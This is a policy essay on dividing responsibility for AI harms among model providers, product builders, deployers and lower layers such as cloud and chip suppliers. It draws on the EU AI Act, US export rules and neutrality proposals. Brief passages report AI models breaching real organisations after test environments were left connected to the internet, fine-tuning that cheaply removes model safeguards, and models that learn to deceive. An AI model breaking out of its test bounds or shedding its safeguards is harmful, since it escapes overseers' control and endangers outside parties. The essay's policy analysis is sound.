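If only the model supplier is liable for harm, it could pay the companies that build products on its model to do their part, since every dollar of harm they prevent saves the supplier a dollar in damages. It might also make testing a condition of access to the model, but then it would have to check the work of thousands of customers. If only the customers are liable, each would have to persuade the supplier to fix the model and verify that it had.

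In Laufer and colleagues' game, the cheapest way to make a product safe usually involves both companies, even when they are equally good at it. Bringing the product's safety to 1.00 would cost one company 1.00 if it worked alone. If two companies each did half, each would spend 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Laufer therefore argues in Fast Company Middle East that debates over which single actor is best placed to prevent harm "miss the point". That goes a little too far, because it still makes sense to ask which company is best placed to take a single precaution, such as testing how the model responds to names.

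## Dividing duties between layers: the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives each company in the supply chain its own duties. It has been in force since August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. It binds companies that supply models or AI products in the EU, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Early drafts left out model providers almost entirely, and the final law still reflects that approach in places.

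### How the drafts changed

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 attached most duties to a list of high-risk uses, including recruitment. The list did not cover a model that A sold for no particular purpose. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the national governments' negotiations in the Council of the EU, proposed an article that would exclude A from the Act's scope if it only supplied a general-purpose system. A company that gave the system a high-risk purpose would take on the provider's duties.

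The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed nearly the opposite. Before selling a general-purpose system, a developer would have needed a conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that the system meets the legal requirements. The institute repeated a warning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that if the Act excluded general-purpose systems, customers would bear full responsibility for any damage and have no proper way to seek redress from the developer, even if the developer had helped them comply.

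The institute's plan called for developers to comply fully with the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the other high-risk rules "to the fullest extent possible". But, as Boine and Rolnick pointed out, a provider can't choose accuracy targets to suit every possible use.

In December 2022 the Council adopted a compromise under which general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses would have to meet a version of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt for them later. A provider could opt out by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, in good faith, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had warned that this clause could reward providers for not looking for misuse.

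The European Parliament's position of June 2023 had no such opt-out. It would have required every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check its data sources for bias, and register the model in an EU database, however its customers used the model. Parliament also wanted to make unfair contract terms unenforceable when a supplier of AI components imposed them on a small company.

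Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, a few weeks after Italy, France and Germany called for self-regulation. The final law, adopted in 2024, does not include the ban on unfair terms. It places light duties on nearly all providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on the providers of the most capable models. Duties that depend on a particular use fall on the companies that build and use the product.

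### Which models the Act covers

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if this number exceeds 10^23 and the model can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines exclude narrow models even above that threshold, such as one that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech.

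Article 51 adds a category for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and whose failures could do serious damage across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, taking into account its abilities and how many businesses and people use it.

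### What every model provider must do

Article 53 contains four main duties. The provider has to:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
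- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

None of these requires A to predict what B will build. The summary also helps people outside the supply chain, such as a musician who suspects that a model was trained on her songs. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) points out that rights holders can't inspect the training data, so the summary is their only routine source of information. It also notes that the summary is designed more for regulators than for people trying to enforce their rights. The musician may learn which large collections the provider used, but not whether her songs were in them.

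Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and architecture and let anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if the provider charges for it, or if its licence limits use to research or requires separate permission from companies with very many users. A model with licence terms like those of Meta's Llama would therefore probably not qualify. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

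The reasoning for exempting open models is that a provider loses control of a model once it publishes it. Teichmann (2026) defends this in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* as an application of the broader principle that responsibility should follow control. But a provider could easily write down a model's known limits before releasing it. A better justification is that builders can study an open model for themselves, although this won't show them how its maker trained it.

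### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the authorities; and protect the models against theft and attack.

These duties are broad, so the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, arranged for independent experts to draft a voluntary Code of Practice. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it requires providers to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.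 Providers must also look for other systemic risks that their own models may create.

The provider then tests the model under realistic conditions, for example as an agent with tools, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for later improvements in the model's capabilities. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

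Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that they can expect more requests for information and less trust than signatories.

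Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company has complied with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would mean that the authorities assumed compliance unless someone showed otherwise. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code does create one, which contradicts the amended Act. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate how they comply, but the AI Office can still disagree.

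A could reasonably argue that hiring bias isn't a systemic risk, in which case Article 55 would not require A to test for it. A systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, the largest gap came from a small Llama model. However, the Commission includes threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and a biased model can affect many products.

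### The hiring tool under the Act

B builds the ranking tool and sells it under its own name, so B is the provider of a high-risk AI system. The Act's exception for minor tasks doesn't apply to B because ranking applicants involves profiling them. C is the deployer. The table shows the main duties and when they apply.

| Company | Main duties | When |
|---|---|---|
| A, as model provider | Document the model, inform B, have a copyright policy and publish a training summary; if the model has systemic risk, also the duties in Article 55 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026; for models on the market before August 2, 2025, generally from August 2, 2027 |
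| A, as supplier to a high-risk product | Agree in writing with B what information, technical access and help B will get | December 2, 2027 |
| B | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep documentation and logs, design for human review, test accuracy, assess and register the tool, and monitor it after sale | December 2, 2027 |
| C | Follow B's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the tool | December 2, 2027 |

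B would carry out the conformity assessment itself, since hiring tools don't need an outside assessor. A rejected applicant could ask C to explain what part the tool played in the decision. C could answer only with what it had learned from B, some of which would have come from A.

The second row comes from Article 25, which governs what suppliers owe the maker of a high-risk product. The July amendment explicitly names AI models in this provision. It also excuses suppliers of most free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Under a literal reading, a company that publishes an open model would need a written agreement with every builder that uses the model in a hiring tool, including builders it has never heard of. Regulators will probably have to interpret the provision more practically.

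#### If B fine-tunes the model

B is already responsible for the hiring tool. If B fine-tunes the model, it may also become a model provider, with its own duties under Article 53. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. B then has to document only its own changes.

B will almost never cross this threshold. Suppose A used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 400 billion parameters. B would need to use more than a third of that, or 10^25, to become a provider. Suppose B fine-tunes the model on 50,000 past applications of about 2,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/40,000 of the threshold. If B doesn't know how much compute A used, the guidelines set the threshold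 at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

A therefore remains the provider of the original model. B is responsible for the job applications it added, because the Act's data rules for high-risk systems cover them.

#### If A's terms forbid hiring

Even if A bans hiring uses, Article 53 still requires it to document the model and inform the companies that build on it. That information includes A's acceptable use policy. B would be breaking its contract and would still be fully responsible for the tool.

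The ban matters more when A supplies a finished general-purpose product, such as a chatbot. If another company turns that product into a high-risk system, that company becomes the system's provider, and A must help by supplying documentation, describing the product's known limitations and the ways it fails, and giving technical access for testing. A owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, which it can do by adding a sentence to its terms. This exemption is what remains of the Council's 2022 opt-out, but it is much narrower because it removes only the duty to help.

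If a recruiter ranks résumés with a chatbot whose policy forbids it, C might avoid its notice duties under Colorado's act. Under the EU's Act, C would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the long list of duties shown for B in the table. Few employers are likely to realise this.

The chatbot's maker can't rely entirely on a disclaimer either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Forbidding those uses isn't enough if the same materials indicate that they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The guidelines are better than Colorado's exception in this respect, because a company couldn't promote its chatbot to recruiters and then disclaim responsibility for the results in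 its terms of service.

### Why the model rules came first

The amendment moved the start date of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* notes that the amendment took effect on July 27, less than a week before the first of the original deadlines. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

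The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over model providers, which began on August 2, 2026. For now, the EU can enforce A's duties under the Act but not most of B's or C's, which is almost the reverse of application-only regulation. Article 25 was also postponed, so A doesn't yet have to reach a written agreement with B. Until December 2027, the applicant has to rely mainly on discrimination and data-protection law.

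B may gain even more time. If it puts the tool on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This condition could matter a great deal for products that depend on hosted models, which providers regularly retire. If replacing A's model with its successor counts as a significant change, B's exemption won't last long. If it doesn't, the tool could acquire new biases without ever coming under the new rules.

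### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces the rules through the AI Office. Christoph explains that the Commission can first demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself, with access that can extend to source code, and finally require the provider to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, and for Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion.

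The European Commission prefers to discuss problems with a provider first, in "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if these are not enough. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Such an order could also hurt the provider's customers, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed.

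The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked recipients, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* warns that answering a "Simple request for information" was harder than it sounds. The requests are a preliminary step and don't mean the AI Office has found a violation.

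A harder case arose after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests. A configuration mistake had left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report from Euronews' October article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the AI Office was investigating both companies. It adds that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. It is unclear whether the AI Office has opened formal proceedings.

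The exception for models that a company uses only for research or development before release is a likely point of dispute. It could protect a company whose unreleased model escapes from a test and causes damage outside the company. The exception is harder to invoke for a model already on sale, and Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its use. If companies successfully argued that the exception applies to laboratory accidents, the Act would have the same gap for those accidents as regulation that covers only applications.

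The AI Office supervises A for its model, while national authorities will supervise B and C for the hiring tool. If A built the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. Companies in B's position can complain to the Commission about a model provider. The applicant can't use the general complaints tool against A, because Help Net Security notes that it doesn't accept complaints about a model provider's duties.

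### What B learns about A's model

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) tests these rules on almost exactly this example. University researchers worked with software and compliance staff at a bank to turn the high-risk requirements into questions that the maker of a hiring tool should be able to answer. These include which features of a candidate the tool treats as predictors of good performance, and what happens to the scores if the supplier updates its model.

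They found that the maker may be unable to answer some of these questions because the Act lets the supplier withhold information. What the supplier must give the maker, listed in Annex XII, is a strict subset of what it must prepare for the authorities, listed in Annex XI. Annex XI includes the main design choices in training and, where applicable, the methods the supplier used to detect biases in its data. Annex XII covers the type and origin of the data and how the supplier curated it, but not the methods for detecting bias. The maker is legally responsible for the fairness of the hiring tool but is entitled to less information about its most important component than the authorities are.

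Trade secrets are the main justification. A has hundreds or thousands of customers, some of which may become competitors, and it can reasonably object to telling them all how it trains models. Punzi and colleagues accept that such restrictions may be proportionate. B can also find out how the model behaves without knowing how A trained it. Punzi and colleagues' examples of useful evidence include testing the tool with invented applicants and removing parts of a résumé to see how the score changes, and B can do both with API access. But B can't easily get an explanation of the bias it finds, or assurance that the next version won't be worse.

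A modest reform would make A share its bias test results as well as its description of the data. These results reveal little about how A trained the model. But the Act would first have to require such tests, which it doesn't do for an ordinary general-purpose model. The July amendment makes testing legally easier by allowing model providers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when artificial or anonymous data won't work. The permission explicitly creates no obligation to test.

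The written agreement that Article 25 will require is supposed to fill the remaining gaps, but the Act leaves most of the agreement's content to A and B. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. A start-up will probably have to accept A's terms, without the protection against unfair terms that Parliament proposed.

Voluntary terms could still help, because a small company can point to an official text when it asks for more. Punzi and colleagues mention existing clauses for public purchasers and sample clauses from a lawyers' association. The law also requires the agreement to enable B "to fully comply" with its obligations, so if A refused to provide anything useful, B could claim that the agreement didn't meet this standard. But B would then be in a legal dispute with a supplier it depends on.

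### Compute as a measure of risk

Training compute is a poor measure of danger. A company can improve a model after training with little extra compute, and a small model can be more biased than a large one. But compute is easy to count, and a provider can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The Act also treats the 10^25 threshold as a presumption, so the Commission can include models below it or exempt models above it. If the AI Office uses that power, the threshold helps it decide which models to examine first.

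The one-third rule for modifications is harder to defend. Williams and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. A company could do this to a powerful open model and stay far below the threshold, while a company that spent much more on teaching the model Estonian might cross it. Teichmann suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the company has repurposed it for a high-risk use.

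The first suggestion would track danger better, but every builder would have to test its fine-tuned model to learn whether the law applied. Under the compute rule, thousands of harmless builders can find out quickly. It would make sense to keep the compute rule for them and add a separate rule for companies that knowingly weaken safeguards, as Williams and colleagues propose. In the meantime, the safety margin in the Code of Practice puts some of this work on the original provider.

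### A small office with large powers

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The July amendment gave the office more to do, including supervising AI products whose makers also trained the underlying model.

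The office has some advantages over larger regulators. It deals with few companies and doesn't have to wait for a national authority to act. Teichmann notes that Ireland's regulator in effect determined how quickly the EU's data-protection law was enforced across Europe, because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. Requesting documents also costs the office much less than answering the request costs the company.

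Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That focus makes sense for the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would leave the office little time to check whether thousands of ordinary builders get the information they are entitled to. The office would have to learn about most failures from builders willing to report their own suppliers.

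## Whether position in the stack matters, and how far down oversight should go

Some people would leave company A out of AI governance simply because it sits beneath company B's product. The case against doing so is short:

1. Governance should consider any company whose choices materially change the risk of harm.
2. A company that supplies something beneath an application can be such a company.
3. Its place beneath the application changes neither of these points.

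Therefore position alone is no ground for exclusion.

"Considering" a company here means asking whether a duty on it would do any good. The word "materially" excludes companies whose choices make only a trivial difference. Gao and colleagues' hiring audit supports the second premise because it found that the bias varied with the model.

People often overlook the third premise, that a company's position in the stack does not itself change the risk. Suppose A, which supplies the model behind B's hiring tool, buys B. A is no longer beneath another company's product, but the risk is the same because the model still ranks the same applicants in the same order and the same people miss out. The purchase may justify giving A more duties, but the reason would be that A now knows about the hiring tool and can redesign it, not that its position has changed.

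dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* places responsibility on whoever controlled the relevant choices. A model's developer would answer for how it trained and released the model, the builder for what it allowed the product to do, and the user for misusing it on purpose. This principle can protect suppliers too. The essay complains that debates about open-weight models often treat the decision to release a model as the only one that counts. On its view, a builder that lets a model spend a customer's money without human review has made a choice of its own.

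The argument doesn't show that A should have the same duties as B, or any particular duty. A regulator could decide that negligence law already makes A careful enough and leave it alone. But anyone who wants to exempt A needs a reason besides its position, such as the cost of compliance or A's ignorance of how customers use its model, and has to show that the reason applies to A.

### Cloud companies, chip makers, software authors and electricity suppliers

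Critics can reply that this argument applies to too many suppliers. B's tool also needs a cloud company's servers, Nvidia's chips, dozens of free software libraries and electricity. If the electricity company had cut off the data centre, the tool would not have ranked anyone, but it would be silly to hold that company responsible for the ranking. The argument therefore needs a limit on how far down the stack it applies.

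Lawmakers could ask whether a supplier contributes something distinctive to the risk, knows about it, and can reduce it at reasonable cost, and whether customers could easily replace the supplier. The table applies these tests to the biased hiring tool and to a more dangerous case, in which a hostile government trains a model for cyberattacks.

| Supplier | Distinctive contribution | Knowledge | Power to act at reasonable cost | Easily replaced? |
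|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Large in hiring, because its training shapes every answer; large for cyberattacks if the attacker starts from its model | Knows how the model behaves, but often not what customers build | Can test, repair and warn; can refuse customers if it hosts the model | Sometimes, but few companies make the leading models |
| Cloud company | Almost none in hiring; large for cyberattacks if it rents out the computing | Knows who rents how much, but usually not why | Can check customers and suspend them, but can't repair their models | Sometimes, but three companies dominate |
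| Maker of advanced AI chips | Almost none in hiring; large for cyberattacks | Knows its buyers, but less about who uses the chips later | Can screen buyers and perhaps track chips | With difficulty, though competitors are gaining |
| Author of a software library | Usually small, but large if the library itself is faulty | Knows about faults that people report, but seldom who uses the library | Can publish a correction, but can't make anyone install it | Often |
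| Electricity supplier | None that is specific to AI | Knows how much power a site uses | Can only cut off the whole site | Often not, because many areas have one network |

Distinctive contribution is the most useful of these tests. The hiring tool runs on the same electricity as a bakery, and the supplier can't change it to make the ranking fairer. Chips are much the same in the hiring case. But training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips, so in the cyberattack case the chip maker and the cloud company supply something that the attacker badly needs and may struggle to get elsewhere. How far down oversight should go therefore depends on the risk, since a cut-off deep enough for weapons would be too deep for hiring bias.

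A software library could fall on either side. Most libraries have no more influence on a ranking than electricity does, but the text reader in Hopkins and colleagues' example would itself cause the unfairness by garbling foreign diplomas. Its author may be an unpaid volunteer who has never heard of B, so it makes more sense to place the duty on B, which chose the library and can test it on a few foreign diplomas. The case for placing a duty on the supplier is much stronger if it is a company that sells the software for hiring.

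Whether a supplier is easy to replace matters only for some duties. If a cloud company turns away a suspicious customer and five competitors would take the business, the refusal achieves little unless the law binds all six. But a supplier can't excuse a flaw in its own product by pointing out that customers could have gone elsewhere. If replaceability were the only test, oversight would cover the electricity company, which is often hard to replace, and leave out a model provider with several strong competitors, even if it had tested its model badly.

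How easily a supplier can be replaced can also change quickly. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports an estimate by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent between 2023 and 2025. A law that covered Nvidia only because its customers could not replace it might soon need rewriting.

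Knowledge alone is also a poor test, because a supplier can benefit from not asking questions, as under Colorado's actual-knowledge exception. The US government recently wrote a very different knowledge test for chip sellers.

### What chip sellers have to ask

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Most of the industry believed that Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. In July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot AI had used restricted Nvidia servers in this way, through Thailand (Truth on the Market, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026).

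The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tries to stop this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in effect since November 19. A seller needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), one Nvidia H100 chip counts as 15,832 units, so 758 chips exceed the limit. A data centre with 2,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies (about 11.1 million units) without triggering the new requirement, but not 800 (about 12.7 million).

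The seller has to find out who its customer's customers are, and who owns them. It counts as knowing about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of that use. If a foreign data centre won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead, so the seller gains nothing by not asking. Colorado's legislators could have written a similar rule for model providers whose customers won't say whether they are building hiring tools.

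The duties also continue after the sale. If a data centre later rents too much computing to the listed companies, its owner or operator needs permission, even though the chips arrived lawfully (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

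This rule also takes account of use. It exempts data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. Lawmakers can therefore regulate a low layer of the stack without treating everything built on it as equally dangerous.

But the rule has a narrow purpose, and it doesn't imply that cloud companies should look for bias in hiring tools. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026 but not the Senate, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over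 China's Access To AI Chips*.

The same rule removed an export control on the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The control was part of a Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced, so removing it changed little in practice. Still, US export policy now covers the two layers beneath the model but no longer includes this control on the model itself. The US government does not seem to think that a supplier can be too far down the stack to regulate.

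### Whether chip makers can track their chips

A duty is reasonable only if the supplier can perform it at a reasonable cost, and suppliers have an interest in saying they can't. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, which could mean inspections, statements from the companies that hold them, or a signal from the chip itself. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, it would also make chip makers report credible information about diverted chips.

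In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. There is no written record of this, and Nvidia did not comment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some foreign customers to install software that can track the location of its processors. It also reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed in early December.

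Tracking a chip's location suits a rule about who may use chips, but it wouldn't help find a biased model because it doesn't show what the chip is computing. Regulators should also be somewhat suspicious when companies say that something they would have to do is infeasible, including when model providers say this about monitoring their customers.

### Cloud companies as a source of evidence

A cloud company could help regulators check what model providers report, without being responsible for what the models do. The EU's law and several American proposals depend on how much computing a developer used to train its model, and the developer usually supplies that figure itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to verify such figures. When a developer trains on rented servers, the cloud company's bills and records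 could provide a rough check.

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports from cloud companies that hosted very large computing clusters, capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A milder proposal from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). A voluntary scheme intrudes less on customers' privacy, but a cloud company may hesitate to report a customer that pays it millions.

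Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can follow the companies that are scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, by tracking the resources it consumes. But Caputo also sees growing evidence that developers are relying less on ever-larger pretraining runs, which would make those resources a worse guide to what a model can do.

### The claim that a model is neutral infrastructure

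Model providers can also argue that they supply neutral infrastructure, and so should no more be held responsible for a biased ranking than a telephone company is for a fraudulent call.

The comparison with a telephone company fails because a telephone company carries words that the caller chose, whereas a model produces the score or sentence itself. The provider has already influenced that output by choosing the training data and deciding which requests the model should refuse. If a telephone line changed callers' words depending on their names, people would blame the telephone company.

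Even a perfect comparison wouldn't justify excluding model suppliers, since governments often regulate infrastructure because other people depend on it. Ramzanali and Rajan note that English courts have required innkeepers to serve travellers without unfair discrimination since at least the fourteenth century. Lawmakers later placed similar duties on railways, telephone networks and banks. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that foundation models are now this kind of essential infrastructure. Nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up programme, were built around AI from the beginning, and nearly all of them depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

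Ramzanali and Rajan's January 2026 proposal would make it illegal for a model provider to discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers. The ban would cover prices, speed, reliability and access to new versions, and it would apply even if the provider owned or had invested in one of the customers. A provider also couldn't favour its partners when computing power was scarce, charge customers for switching to another model, or use customers' private business information to compete with them.

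Model providers have strong incentives not to be neutral, which is the reason for such a rule. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, which competed with its own coding tool, over Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, press reports in January 2026 suggested that Anthropic had also limited how xAI, another competitor, used its models through the coding tool Cursor. Cloud companies, one layer below, have similar conflicts. The Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve a model provider it had partnered with.

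Opponents reply that competition already constrains the providers, and shifts in market share offer some support for this. OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, when Anthropic had 40 percent. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a succession of temporary leaders can still do lasting damage to the start-ups that depend on them. That is possible, but their evidence of discrimination by model providers consists mainly of two episodes, both involving Anthropic and coding tools. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend its existing rules on digital gatekeepers to generative AI services.

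A neutrality rule would do nothing by itself for the rejected job applicant. A would comply with the rule if it sold the same biased model to every maker of hiring tools at the same price. The rule protects builders from providers, so other rules would be needed to protect the public.

### Serving every customer and refusing harmful ones

A duty to treat customers equally can conflict with a duty to refuse harmful ones. A provider may keep serving a customer it distrusts because it fears a discrimination lawsuit, or refuse anyone slightly risky because it fears liability for harm. It can also refuse service to hurt a competitor and pretend that safety was the reason.

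Under the exceptions in Ramzanali and Rajan's draft, a provider wouldn't have to serve companies under sanctions or under a foreign adversary's control. It could also do whatever the law required, and act against security incidents and malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity. These exceptions clearly cover a fraudster, but it is less clear whether they cover an honest but careless builder. If A learns that B has never tested its hiring tool for bias, B isn't being malicious, and A can't be sure that B is breaking discrimination law, so A would have to argue that cutting B off was reasonable.

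There are several ways to reduce the conflict, and they work well together:

- **Apply the same conditions to everyone.** A could require bias tests from every company that uses its model for hiring, including any recruitment service that A runs itself. The draft already makes providers publish their policies on denying service. A provider that exempts its own product from a "safety" rule has probably revealed its motive.
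- **Put the most important refusals in law.** Since the draft protects good-faith compliance with the law, a statutory duty to refuse certain customers would override the duty to serve them. A would then have to defend fewer refusals as its own judgment.
- **Require notice and reasons.** Except in an emergency, A could warn B, explain what is wrong and give it time to fix the problem. The draft doesn't require this.

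Written reasons would have helped in the Windsurf case. Anthropic's spokesperson first said the company was prioritising capacity for sustainable partnerships. Two days after Windsurf learned of the cut-off, co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". If Kaplan had said nothing, a court would have had trouble telling a shortage of computing capacity from an attempt to weaken a competitor.

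A supplier can treat customers equally without giving them all the same model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners working on cyber defence, it treated companies differently because their situations differed. Refusing a qualified security company because it competed with an Anthropic product would be discrimination.

### Regulating large developers as companies

All these questions assume that the law should sort companies by what they supply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that, for the most advanced AI, the law should instead regulate the company as a whole. Their Carnegie Endowment proposal compares AI developers to banks and insurers. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current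 one.

They think rules triggered by a model's properties go out of date too quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual computing threshold. Computing is also hard to count, because regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to produce synthetic training data. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would be worse, because it would discourage developers from looking for such behaviour.

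Rules on how AI is used have different problems. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users can hardly be expected to find and fix this. Such rules can also reach much further than intended. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under a bill Texas considered in 2025, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

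Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because some of the risks lie in how a company guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its models internally. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its own processes fail.

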